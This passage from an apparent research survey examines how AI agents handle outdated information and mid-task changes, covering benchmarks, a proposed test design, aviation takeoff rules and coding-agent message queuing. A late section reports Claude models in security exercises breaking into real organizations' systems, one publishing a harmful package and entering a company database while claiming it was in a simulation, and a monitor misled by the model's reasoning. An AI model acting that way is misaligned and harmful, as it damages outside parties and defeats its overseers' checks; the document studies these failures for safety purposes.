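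StateMirror missed 390 actions, mostly because it never extracted the relevant premise. Only 13 misses came from checking a premise against the actual files, which supports the view that finding premises is harder than checking them. StateMirror's task is also easier than a safety guard's, because it looks for actions that can't run as intended, while an action that a guard should stop, such as an £80 refund over a £50 limit, may run without error.

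Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *StateWise*, look for premises among the notes an agent has stored from earlier work. Suppose an agent's notes wrongly state that a branch of a code project is unprotected, and it proposes to overwrite the branch's history. StateWise changes that one note, has the model plan again, and compares the proposals. A record $r$ is critical to the decision if

$$P(T, I_r(S)) \neq P(T, S)$$

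Here $P$ is the model's plan, $T$ is the task, $S$ is the set of stored records, and $I_r(S)$ is $S$ with only record $r$ changed or removed. StateWise then verifies each critical record by inspecting the project or asking the developer, and the agent plans again from the corrected records.

With one wrong record in its notes, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly completed 38.7% of 150 coding tasks and did something unsafe in 42.7%. With StateWise, it completed 93.3% correctly and did nothing unsafe. That is more than the 80.7% it completed when all its notes were correct, so correcting the notes can't account for the whole gain. StateWise also checks the revised action and can ask a simulated developer questions.

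On another set of 150 cases, an agent told to inspect the project and refresh any relevant information was correct 42.0% of the time, compared with 88.7% for StateWise. The agent refreshed something in 105 of the 150 cases, but it chose what to look at.

The method has limitations. If two notes support the same mistake, changing only one may not change the plan. A model may also propose something different the second time by chance. StateWise can only test records the agent has, so it wouldn't discover a new user of a file if the agent had no note about users. Designers must still specify which kinds of record can affect which actions, and how to verify them.

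Some evidence suggests that the problem arises in ordinary work. Peng and colleagues examined 100 coding sessions with real users and found 40 likely cases in which an agent relied on outdated information and then failed, needed correcting or made an unsafe change. A language model picked out the candidates, so the count is approximate.

### Leaving the check to a stronger model

A more capable model might recheck its premises without a guard. Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026), in *EnvOS*, tested this on two office tasks. In one, the agent booked a clinic appointment whose location changed after the agent had read it. In the other, it approved an insurance claim after the policy's limit had changed. The correct payment was

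$$\min(\text{claim} - \text{deductible},\ \text{current limit})$$

The agent could look up the current information at any time. The experiment varied what it saw just before confirming.

| Model and task | Nothing extra | Reminder and link | Current value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, clinic | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Claude Opus 5, insurance | 10 of 10 | – | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, insurance | 1 of 10 | – | 9 of 10 |
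| Gemini 3.1 Pro, insurance | 0 of 10 | – | 5 of 10 |

Opus 5 rechecked the policy in every insurance run without a reminder, but it followed the link in only one of the 16 clinic runs. The insurance instructions referred to the policy in force at approval, which may have prompted it to check. If so, even a strong model benefits when its instructions mention the premise it needs to check. But the samples are small, and the tasks differ in other ways. Following the reminder also took extra steps, and the agent had a limited number of actions.

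Liu, Fang and Qian (2026) found similar results in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*. They changed files after agents had read them, then asked questions about the contents. Claude Sonnet 5 answered 20 of 40 questions correctly without help and 26 when alerted that a file had changed. Claude Sonnet 5, GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each answered all 40 correctly when the harness corrected or removed the outdated text in the model's record.

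One reason may be that models struggle to work out the current state from a long history. In *When Context Changes* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol identified the current state in 9 of 40 cases when given a full log of operations, and in all 40 when given a summary of the current state.

Models sometimes protect other people's changes unprompted. Of three coding tools in *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), only Claude Code's own file-writing tool rejected a write based on an outdated read. But in all 99 valid runs with real models, the agents kept the other party's edit by rereading the file or adding to the end of it.

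A model given current information may not update a plan it has already made. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (2026) describes agents whose memory holds the latest value while their pending action still depends on an old one. The refund agent might have noted the current £50 limit but still have an £80 refund waiting for approval. The guard therefore has to check the refund against the current limit, even when the agent's notes are correct.

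## Testing language models with changes during the task

The experiments on commit guards changed something just before an action took effect. Other tests make the change earlier, while a language model is reasoning or partway through a long task, and measure whether it still reaches the right result.

### Corrections during reasoning

Many language models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026, first released in October 2025) tested what happens when a correction arrives during this reasoning. They altered some of the details in mathematics and programming problems with known answers, then had a model start on the altered version. Partway through, they stopped the model, inserted a message restoring the original details, and let it continue.

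One altered problem asked for the smallest perimeter of a triangle with two sides of 10 units and a third side of prime length. The answer is 22. The correction changed the two sides to 8, allowed any whole number for the third, and asked for the greatest perimeter, which is 31. In symbols, a correction $u$ to a question $q$ is necessary if it changes the right answer $a^*$:

$$a^*(q) \neq a^*(q, u)$$

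The corrections arrived between 10% and 90% of the way through the reasoning the model had produced in an uninterrupted run. Accuracy fell by up to 60%, and late corrections generally lowered it the most. The main results cover three open models from 2025: Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral Small 1.2. Wu and colleagues couldn't run the same test on closed models because their developers don't let outsiders insert text into the reasoning. In a rough substitute test, GPT-5.4-Mini, with its built-in reasoning turned off, made the same kinds of mistakes.

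When the correction came 30% of the way through, about 80% of the errors came from what Wu and colleagues call self-doubt. The model treated the correction as possibly wrong and kept solving the old problem, despite instructions to expect updates. GPT-OSS rarely did this. Another model, GPT-5, labelled the errors, and its labels matched the researchers' on 88% of a sample of 50.

After the correction, the researchers inserted a few sentences into the prompt, written as if by the model, stating that it had verified that the update came from the user and needed to change its reasoning. This removed the loss on the two easier sets of mathematics problems and reduced it on competition mathematics and programming. The models could also reuse some of their earlier work. On programming problems, GPT-OSS never needed more than 110% of the reasoning it wrote when uninterrupted.

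The added sentences are a dangerous fix for an agent that receives unreliable messages, because they falsely stated that the model had verified something. That did no harm here because every correction was genuine, but the same sentences would probably make a model more likely to accept a forged one. Doubting an unexpected message can be reasonable, but the models were wrong to carry on without resolving their doubt.

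When told to answer faster, some models abandoned their reasoning almost immediately, and accuracy on harder problems fell by up to 30%. When the researchers cut the reasoning short and demanded an answer, models often continued reasoning inside the answer, making it up to ten times its usual length.

### Users who change their request

Unlike reasoning about a triangle, using a website can affect the outside world, and an agent may already have filled in a form when the user interrupts. *When Users Change Their Mind* (April 2026) introduced InterruptBench, a test with 165 tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop, a map and a forum. The user interrupts to add a missing detail, correct a mistaken one or withdraw an unnecessary one.

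To time the interruption, the researchers first run the agent on the initial request and count its actions. They then replay that run and send the message 60% of the way through. If the first run took 20 actions, the message arrives after the twelfth.

They measure how quickly an agent adapts with a success curve:

$$SR(k) = \frac{n_k}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of tasks, and $n_k$ is the number that the agent completes within $k$ actions of receiving the user's message. So $SR(10) = 50\%$ means that the agent completed half the tasks within ten actions of receiving the message.

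Completion rates rose steeply for about the first ten actions and then flattened, so an agent that hadn't adapted quickly seldom did so later. When users added a detail, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 had completed about 50% of the tasks after ten actions and 55% after thirty.

| Model (all from 2025) | Detail added | Detail corrected | Detail withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 54% | 52% |
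| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 41% | 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% | 37% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 26% | 30% |
| Qwen3 | 27% | 26% | 28% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% | 18% | 19% |

The labels for corrections and withdrawals in the paper's appendix contradict those in its main text. The table uses the main text's labels, which agree with the success curves.

The researchers also scored runs in which the model never received the message. Opus 4.5 completed 2% of the tasks in which the message would have corrected a detail, but 30% of those in which it would have withdrawn one. The unnecessary detail was probably harmless in many of the withdrawal tasks, although the researchers had tried to exclude such cases.

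Interruptions rarely caused the models to fail tasks they had completed without interruption. When users added a detail, each model failed between one and five such tasks. The models took about as many actions as before but sometimes wrote much more. Haiku 4.5 produced about 1,700 extra tokens (words or parts of words) per task, compared with 138 for Opus 4.5.

In one failure, an agent updated its belief but not its plan. It was comparing walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University when the user added that the journey should start at Randyland, an art museum in Pittsburgh. The agent acknowledged the message but left the old starting point in the form, so it reported the times for the wrong journey.

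### Changes in the world

In *STT-Arena*, released in May 2026, circumstances change during the task while the user's request stays the same. In one of its 227 tasks, an agent arranges an insulin delivery to a clinic. After the vehicle leaves, an emergency shortens the clinic's opening hours, and the agent has to arrange a faster delivery. In 30 of the tasks, the change makes the request impossible to fulfill, and the agent should tell the user.

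| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Impossible | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.8% | 31.3% | 23.7% | 52.2% | 35.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.9% | 29.9% | 24.3% | 52.2% | 34.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.6% | 30.4% | 21.5% | 52.2% | 33.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.2% | 29.9% | 19.8% | 58.9% | 32.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 36.6% | 27.9% | 15.8% | 63.3% | 32.2% |

Opus 4.6 had the best overall score, 35.39%. DeepSeek V3.2 was the best of these five at recognizing impossible tasks but the worst at solving hard ones. Repeated attempts helped, but even when one success in eight attempts was enough, the best model tested this way scored below 50%.

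Failed runs mostly showed three kinds of error. Some agents kept following the old plan, an error called stale-state execution. Some misread the cause of a problem, for example by treating a legal restriction as a technical fault. Others changed their plan but never checked the result, for example by moving supplies to where they were needed without noticing that there weren't enough.

Reacting sooner would prevent only the first kind of error. The failed runs collected by Wang and colleagues support this. In 34 of the 95 runs, the agent responded to a warning or an expression of doubt, usually by making a new plan or trying again. Only four of these responses removed part of the error, and none removed all of it. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the error.

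### A clock that runs while the agent thinks

All three of these tests stop the clock while the model reasons, but *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark released in February, keeps it running. Its agents use a simulated phone with email, messages, a calendar and other apps. If a model takes two minutes to choose an action, two minutes pass on the phone and new messages may arrive. Thinking therefore has the disadvantage of delay, which Russell and Wefald's account subtracts from its benefit.

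In one task, the agent asks colleagues which of them will order a cab, and must order it itself if nobody replies within three minutes. The models in the table date from 2025.

| Model | All tasks | Timed tasks | Timed tasks if thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 42.1% | 0.0% | 34.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.8% | 8.1% | 26.7% |

GPT-5 with high reasoning had the best overall score but completed none of the timed tasks. With minimal reasoning, it completed 5.2% of them, and its overall score fell to 18.2%. Froger and colleagues conclude that agents should think briefly about routine steps and save longer reasoning for difficult ones.

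The cab task resembles deferral because the agent has to hold an intention until a stated time. But the user has already decided what to wait for and for how long, so the agent doesn't have to judge whether waiting is wise.

Another group of tasks adds irrelevant events, such as spam emails. Froger and colleagues check every action that changes something on the phone, so an agent can fail a task by responding to an event it should have ignored. GPT-5 with high reasoning completed 35.4% of these tasks. They also include random tool failures, so the score doesn't show how much the irrelevant events alone lowered it.

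### Finding out and being told

Newer models still have difficulty on newer tests. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LiveGeo*, released in November, gave agents tasks in simulated cities, such as choosing a restaurant that several people can reach in time. While the agent works, the restaurant may close or traffic may get worse. They ran 149 tasks under four conditions:

| Condition | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Average |
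|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 18.1% | 21.5% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| Agent hears of every relevant change | 10.7% | 15.4% | 22.8% | 16.3% |
| Agent must discover the changes | 2.7% | 4.7% | 14.1% | 7.2% |
| Agent must discover them among unrelated events | 1.3% | 1.3% | 13.4% | 5.4% |

(The individual scores in the second row follow from the percentage drops that Zhou and colleagues report.)

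On average, the agents lost 5.6 points when they had to use news they were given, and another 9.1 when they had to find it themselves. One reason is that they stopped looking too early. Across nine models, agents made between 72% and 95% of their queries in the first third of the available time.

Even when the agent noticed every relevant change, it often made the wrong final decision. With no unrelated events, it observed every relevant change in only 14.1% of runs. It decided correctly in 43.1% of those runs. In another 36.4%, it reported the changes correctly but decided wrongly.

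Old information can also keep affecting an agent's work after a user has withdrawn it. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) spread requests over conversations in which users revised what they wanted. The average score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the conversations accumulated outdated information. On another set of tasks, keeping a list of the current requirements raised the average from 0.367 to 0.467. This fits Chowdhury's finding that agents did better with a fresh summary than with the full message history.

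### Rewarding adaptation and rewarding judgment

An agent could get full marks on InterruptBench, STT-Arena and the interruptible-reasoning test by accepting every piece of news and immediately acting on it correctly. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only "single, useful updates". Every message in InterruptBench was meant to be essential to the right answer, and STT-Arena kept a task only if the change made the original plan fail. *SWE-Shift* (2026), which introduces 120 changes into coding tasks, also excludes changes that don't matter.

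These choices make sense for measuring whether an agent can adapt, since it has nothing to adapt to when a change doesn't matter. But the scores don't measure whether the agent can judge when to adapt, because an agent that stopped for every false alarm would score as well as one that checked each one before stopping.

*Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, October 2026) is the test that comes closest to measuring this judgment. In its 200 tasks, a main agent gives parts of its work to other agents and continues while they finish. Their reports may be correct, incomplete, out of date or duplicates. In one task, a report of an earlier offer arrives after the main agent has saved a new agreement to buy something for $42, and the agent should leave the agreement unchanged.

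Each task has a list of changes the agent must make, work it must preserve, changes it must not make and checks it must perform. With $P$ as the average score on whichever of these apply and $Q$ as the score for the outcome, the total is

$$100 \times \frac{P + Q}{2}$$

In one run, GPT-5.6 Terra made the required changes and preserved the earlier work but didn't check its revision. No change was prohibited, and the outcome was right, so $P$ was 2/3, $Q$ was 1, and the total was 83.3.

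Nine models scored between 19.2 (Gemini 3 Flash) and 45.1 (Claude Sonnet 5). The average was 40.2 on tasks with outdated reports and only 8.6 on those with duplicates. Some runs that scored zero ended before the report arrived, so the low average for duplicates doesn't prove that agents repeated work unnecessarily.

More frequent reconsideration helped very little. When Zeng and colleagues told three models to rebuild their plan after every report, scores rose by 2.6 to 3.5 points, and the number of model calls rose by 7.5% to 10.2%. Holding the reports back looked more promising. All nine models completed more tasks when the harness delivered every report together at the end, with an average completion rate of 29.7%, compared with 26.0% when reports arrived one at a time. But the helper agents ran separately under the two conditions, so they may have produced different reports. The tasks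 also gave no credit for finishing early, so waiting did little harm unless a run reached its 40-minute limit.

*Async-RBench* penalizes an agent for acting on an outdated report, which is an advance. But it doesn't test whether the agent chose a good moment to respond, and it weights process and outcome equally instead of adding up the damage from each mistake.

### Four versions of each task

A more direct test of judgment, which remains only a proposal, would combine features of these benchmarks and give each task four versions. In the record-moving example, a message about unreadable dates arrives partway through a batch:

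| Version | Situation | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent true news | The dates are wrong, and the agent is about to delete the old copies | Stop before the deletion |
| True news that can wait | The dates are wrong, but five records remain in the batch and every step is reversible | Finish the batch, then convert the dates |
| Irrelevant news | The dates are wrong in a database the task doesn't use | Carry on |
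| False news | The dates are fine, and every step is reversible | Finish the batch, check, then carry on |

The messages should be as similar as possible in wording and tone, for the same reason that ShiftGuard paired harmful changes with similar harmless ones. If only urgent messages contained the word "urgent", an agent could pass the test without examining its situation. To make the irrelevant version harder to spot, the message could identify the database by a code that the agent has to look up.

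Suppose an agent completes 25 episodes of each version. Always waiting for a stopping point and then checking gives the right answer in 75 episodes, while always switching at once gives it only in the 25 urgent ones.

Now suppose that an agent loses 10 points for missing urgent news and 1 point for any other mistake. An agent that always switches at once makes 75 minor mistakes and loses 75 points, while one that always waits misses urgent news 25 times and loses 250, so switching at once now ranks above waiting.

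| Policy | Right responses | Loss if every mistake costs 1 | Loss if missing urgent news costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch at once | 25 | 75 | 75 |
| Wait, then check | 75 | 25 | 250 |
| Ignore all news | 50 | 50 | 275 |
| Check at once, then decide | 90 | 30 | 52.5 |

The last row assumes that each check lowers the score by 0.2 and leads to the right response 90% of the time in every version. The agent loses 20 from checks, 25 from missing an average of 2.5 urgent messages, and 7.5 from other mistakes. Unlike the simple policies, it does fairly well under both ways of scoring.

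The result also depends on how common urgent news is. Let $u$ be the share of messages that are urgent and $c$ the cost of missing one. Switching at once is better than waiting if

$$1 - u < uc, \quad \text{or} \quad u > \frac{1}{1+c}$$

When $c$ is 10, the threshold is about 9%. If only 5 messages in 100 are urgent, switching at once loses 95 and waiting loses 50. The overall score on a benchmark with equal numbers of each version can't be used to tell which policy would work best in a particular office. The benchmark should therefore have a separate score for each version, so that people can weight the scores by their own proportions and losses.

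### Setting the right answer

The designer of a test knows what each mistake costs, because the designer built the task. The earlier figures can therefore supply an answer key. A bad record takes 2 minutes to repair, stopping mid-batch costs 15, and a perfect check takes 2. With ten records left and no deletion ahead, the average loss in minutes depends on how often the sender's reports are true:

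| Share of the sender's reports that are true | Finish the batch | Check first | Stop at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | **6** | 6.5 | 15 |
| 60% | 12 | **11** | 15 |
| 95% | 19 | 16.25 | **15** |

The right response to the same message is different in each row. The test is fair only if the agent can find out how reliable the sender is, for example from a log of past reports.

The answer key should depend on what the agent could have known, not on whether the report turned out to be true. If 95% of the sender's reports are true, stopping is the right decision even when the report is false. The false version of a task therefore needs an unreliable sender or an easy way to check the report. Otherwise, agents would lose points for good decisions that turned out badly.

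Scoring an agent by the minutes it loses compared with the best option is more informative than marking each response right or wrong. At 60%, finishing the batch instead of checking loses 1 minute on average, while stopping loses 4. An agent shouldn't lose many points for choosing an option that is only slightly worse than the best one.

The designer's estimates of repair time could also be wrong. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) describes a way to check them by running an agent twice from the same state, once with an attempt to recover from missing or outdated information and once without. The comparison identifies runs that the recovery attempt saved and runs that it ruined. For the four-version test, a designer could copy the database when the message arrives, stop the batch on one copy and finish it on the other, then measure how long each copy takes to repair.

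### Failing to notice or choosing to wait

An agent that finishes its batch may have decided to wait, or it may have missed the message. Comparing the versions helps show which happened without relying on the agent's own explanation. If the agent finishes when the news can wait but stops when the same news is urgent, it probably noticed the message and weighed it.

This inference needs a control, because a cautious agent might pause before any deletion. The designer should also run the urgent version without the message. If the agent stops just as often, the message made no difference.

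An agent that continues in every version may have missed the news or misjudged its importance. To find out which, the designer can give it the news directly, as Zhou and colleagues did, and see whether it responds correctly. *BlindToChange* (2026) makes a similar distinction with pairs of questions. One question asks about an update directly, while the other doesn't mention the update, even though the update changes its right answer. An agent that gets only the direct question right can find the change when asked about it but doesn't check for it otherwise.

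Researchers can also test an agent's beliefs between actions. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) examined 100 cases in which an agent in a simulated household neglected new feedback in its reasoning. On average, the agents' beliefs were still wrong after the feedback arrived, so they weren't knowingly postponing a response. In the four-version test, researchers should ask a copy of the run questions about its beliefs, since asking the original agent about the dates might draw its attention to a message it had missed.

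Testers could also give the agent a waiting list like the one described earlier and check whether it returns to each message when it should. The list itself might encourage the agent to wait, so some episodes should leave it out. Tests should also check whether the agent returns to its old task after an interruption. *Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption* (2026) tests this with simulated robots that must complete an inserted task and then resume their original route.

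Finally, an agent may fail because the task is too hard, regardless of how it responds to new information. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) accounts for this by comparing runs in which a correction arrives midway with runs that have the final information from the start. The four-version test should include the same comparison and use tasks that agents can usually complete when nothing changes. On *LiveGeo*, even the best of the nine models failed about 74% of the matched tasks when nothing changed, so its response to new information could have decided the result in only a few runs.

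## Rules and behaviour observed in working systems

Airline crews have to settle in advance how they will respond to a fault during takeoff, because they have almost no time to work it out on the runway. Their rule depends on a speed called V1. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in its *Pilot Guide to Takeoff Safety*, defines V1 by two limits:

- It is the highest speed at which the crew can begin to stop and still come to rest on the runway.
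- It is the lowest speed at which the plane can lose an engine, continue, and be 35 feet up by the end of the runway.

Pilots often call V1 the decision speed, which the FAA considers misleading. A pilot who starts deciding at V1 will be going faster by the time the brakes come on. The calculation of V1 assumes that the fault occurs at least a second before V1 and that the pilot has begun to stop by V1. Near that speed, a heavy jet covers 200 to 300 feet per second, so a two-second delay uses up 400 to 600 feet of runway that the crew may not have.

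After V1, the crew should continue the takeoff unless it has reason to think that the plane is unsafe or unable to fly, for example because birds have knocked out both engines. If a warning indicates a lesser fault, the crew believes it immediately but defers its response until the plane is in the air, and then lands if necessary.

In one accident, the copilot's side window opened four knots above V1. The crew tried to stop, and the plane ran off the runway, hit a fence and caught fire. In another, the crew noticed a vibration at 120 knots and waited four to eight seconds for better evidence while it got worse. By the time they began to stop, just after V1, it was too late to stop safely. Two tires had failed, and the plane ended up with its nose in a swamp.

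By the end of 2003, the FAA had records of 97 cases in which a jet overran the runway after its crew abandoned a takeoff. The crew began to stop after V1 in 55% of these cases, and the plane could probably have flown in about 52%. The FAA found virtually no commercial flight on which the crew chose to continue and the plane couldn't fly. Airlines rarely publicize takeoffs that succeed despite a fault, so these records probably understate how often continuing works.

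Stopping becomes more dangerous well before V1. More than 75% of abandoned takeoffs are called off at 80 knots or less, almost always safely. Only about 2%, or roughly 2,900 of the FAA's estimated 143,000, are called off above 120 knots. If nearly all the overruns came from that group, about one in 30 of those high-speed stops ended in an overrun. Crews therefore need a better reason to stop as the plane speeds up. SKYbrary's *Rejected Takeoff* reports that Airbus recommends continuing if a single tire fails within 20 knots of V1 and there is no sign of other damage.

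A fixed boundary works here because the crew has only two options and the physics is well understood. Test pilots measure how quickly they can begin a full stop, and manufacturers add an allowance for pilots who aren't expecting one. Even so, about a third of the overruns happened on wet, snowy or icy runways.

The record-moving agent reaches something like V1 when seven records remain in a batch. From then on, it should finish the batch even if the report is certain to be true, unless it would delete old copies before the batch ends. A change in the tools or the data could alter the repair times and move this point.

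### What agent software does with a new message

Agent software has fixed rules too, but they mostly depend on what the program is doing when a message arrives, whatever the message is about. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, calls it "double texting" when a user sends a second message before the agent has finished with the first. Its hosting service for agents built with LangGraph offers four ways to handle this. The table shows what each would leave behind if the message about dates was true and arrived during the thirteenth batch.

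| Option | What the service does | State of the record-moving job |
|---|---|---|
| Queue (the default) | Finishes the current run, then starts on the message | All 1,000 records moved, with bad dates |
| Reject | Returns an error to the sender and finishes the current run | All 1,000 records moved, and the agent never sees the message |
| Interrupt | Halts the run, keeps its progress and adds the message | 600 records moved, and perhaps a half-finished batch |
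| Roll back | Halts the run, discards its progress and the original request, and starts again with the message | 600 or more records still in the new database, but the agent doesn't know it moved them |

Queuing is the simplest form of deferral, and the service applies it to urgent and trivial news alike. Finishing the whole job first makes sense for the record-moving agent only if the report is very unlikely to be true. LangChain's guide shows that a sender whose message is rejected gets an error and can try again, but rejection is not deferral.

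Interrupting an agent can leave a tool call started but not completed. In LangChain, the designer is responsible for handling or removing such calls. If the designer removes a call from the agent's history without checking whether it already wrote records to the database, the agent may write the same records again.

Rolling back can be the most confusing option, though it looks the cleanest. Like a database rollback, it can't undo outside effects such as a sent email. According to an earlier LangChain guide, the service also deletes the first run completely, so nobody can restart it. The new run therefore begins without the original request, and a follow-up such as "the dates are in the wrong format" would lack the context it needs. Rolling back suits a user who sends a complete new request before the agent has changed anything outside its own records.

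### Steering and queuing in coding agents

Coding agents usually let users choose whether to queue a message or steer the agent with it. In Replit's *Steer or queue follow-up messages*, a queued message waits until the agent's current turn ends, while a steered one joins the turn in progress. A turn is everything the agent does between receiving a request and stopping.

Even a steered message normally waits briefly. GitHub's documentation says its software inserts the message just before the next request to the model, or moves it to the ordinary queue if the turn ends first. OpenClaw's *Steering queue* says steering doesn't interrupt a running tool call, and Kiro's *Queue steering* says the message is delivered at the next safe point.

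Claude Code combines the two, according to Anthropic's documentation. If a user types a message while tool calls are running, the program delivers it as soon as those calls finish, within the same turn. It holds most commands until the turn ends. The user can also take back a queued message or press a key to send it immediately. If the user sends it immediately, work that can run in the background continues while the model reads the message; otherwise, the program interrupts the turn. Pressing Escape always interrupts the turn.

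OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) announced a similar option for its coding agent, Codex, that lets users ask questions and redirect the agent while it works. But one user reported in *A practical Codex app Steer workflow*, a post on OpenAI's forum, that a message sent to steer the agent took effect only after the current turn had finished. This is a single report about one version of the app, but it suggests that people should test what a setting does before relying on it to stop something.

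With steering, the size of a tool call determines how long a new message is delayed. If the record-moving agent writes each batch of 50 in one call, a steered message arrives between batches, when it is safe to stop. If it writes one record per call, the message arrives mid-batch, and the model has to decide whether to finish the batch. If it runs a single script that moves all the remaining records, the message arrives after the job is done. A designer can therefore control much of an agent's deferral by making each tool call end where it is safe to stop.

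The user usually chooses between steering and queuing, and knows how urgent the message is but may not know that the agent is halfway through a batch. The agent has information about its progress, but none about the message's urgency until it reads the message. Steering gives the model both pieces of information, provided that a tool call ends in time.

### How often people interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that in late 2025 and early 2026, new users of Claude Code interrupted it in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users also let it work without approving each action in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. They seem to have moved from checking every step to watching for trouble.

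A sample of 500,000 interruptions shows why people stepped in:

| Reason for interrupting | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
| To change the requirements | 5% |

People interrupted to supply information about six times as often as they did to change the requirements. If the same shares apply to new and experienced users, people interrupted to change the requirements in 0.25% to 0.45% of turns, or one turn in every 220 to 400. Requirements probably change more often than this, because users can also wait for the turn to end and then ask for something different.

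The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so a queued message would rarely have waited long. But the longest 0.1% of turns peaked at more than 45 minutes in early January, and a user with urgent news during one of those would have needed a faster way to reach the agent.

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches. Anthropic cautions that it may have asked unnecessary questions or stopped at the wrong moments. Claude itself classified the reasons for stopping, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking the underlying conversations. The data come from one product, which people use mostly for programming, and do not measure how much harm an interruption caused or prevented.

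### Raising concerns before starting

Under the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models, Claude should ideally raise concerns about a task before starting it rather than abandon it partway. Anthropic compares this to a surgeon with doubts about an operation, who should decline to perform it rather than stop in the middle. Its reason is that an incomplete action can sometimes do more harm than finishing or never starting.

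Like the rule about V1, this moves the decision to a time when stopping is still easy. It works for concerns the agent could have had at the outset, such as an objection to deleting the only copies of some records. It helps less when the reason for concern emerges halfway through. A surgeon who discovers mid-operation that they have the wrong patient shouldn't carry on just because the time for raising doubts has passed.

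### Models that thought they were in a simulation

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four cases in which a troubling fact emerged partway through a task. Claude models were searching for a hidden piece of information in security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to it, and they broke into real organizations' systems.

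Claude Mythos 5 caused Anthropic the most concern. It published a harmful software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed the package. The model used what it obtained to enter a security company's database. Throughout, it described its surroundings as simulated.

The model had plenty of evidence against its belief that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the same model each tool result on its own, the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly identified such signs in only about 1% of its actions. It described the results as part of the simulation in 72% and didn't address the question in 27%. This is the opposite of deferring a belief, because the model had no plan to return to the question and reinterpreted each new piece of evidence to fit its first answer.

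Changing the model's belief did not by itself change its plan. The researchers replayed the run from the point where the model was about to settle on publishing the package, and added clearer signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model took the next step just as often, in about 45% of replays. It abandoned its original route only when a message stated outright that the system was live, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of replays.

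A reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope worked much better, but its effect faded quickly:

| Position of the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| Immediately before the next action | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

An agent that reads a message and sets it aside may therefore fail to act on it a few steps later. If the message can safely wait, the harness should hold it until the stopping point, or repeat it there, rather than rely on the model to remember it.

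The other incidents had somewhat different causes. An internal research model lost contact with its assigned target, tested whether the internet was real, and wrongly concluded that the internet was a replica. It later recognized a real company's name and stopped, but it did so in only 5.5% of replays that ran for up to ten more actions. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but the exercise's command for ending the task didn't work.

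A permitted way to stop might have prevented some of the harm. When researchers gave the internal model a way to end an impossible task, it did so in every replay within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. Once it had begun to debate whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of replays. Designers should therefore give agents a way to stop without completing the task, and tell them how to use it.

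Replays can show what affects a model's next action, because the researchers change one thing and compare the results. They are weaker evidence about how the behavior began, because each replay inherits the model's earlier actions and another model often had to invent the tool results. Anthropic looked for the origin of the biased reasoning in the model's training and found no single root cause.

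The models' own explanations are even weaker evidence. In July, Anthropic reported that the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. It now says it shouldn't have relied only on what Claude said it believed. One of its monitoring programs had a similar problem. It flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it had access to the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it had only the actions and their results. A commit guard that accepts an agent's account of why a premise still holds could be misled in the same way.

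The reports also can't establish how often such failures happen. Anthropic first searched 141,006 runs and found three incidents, but it missed a group of runs that contained the fourth. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. Most of those transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to make this mistake, so dividing four by 481 million wouldn't give a useful rate.

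In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The 82% figure is probably higher than it would be in ordinary use, because the testing program was trying to provoke bad behavior. Any model that concluded it was in a simulation during these tests was also correct.

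## Training agents to choose when to defer

People set the V1 rule and the message settings of coding agents in advance. An agent could instead learn from experience when to change course. Researchers mostly use reinforcement learning for this, in which an agent tries actions and receives a number, called the reward, that measures how good each result is. Over many attempts, the agent adjusts its policy to maximize its long-term reward.

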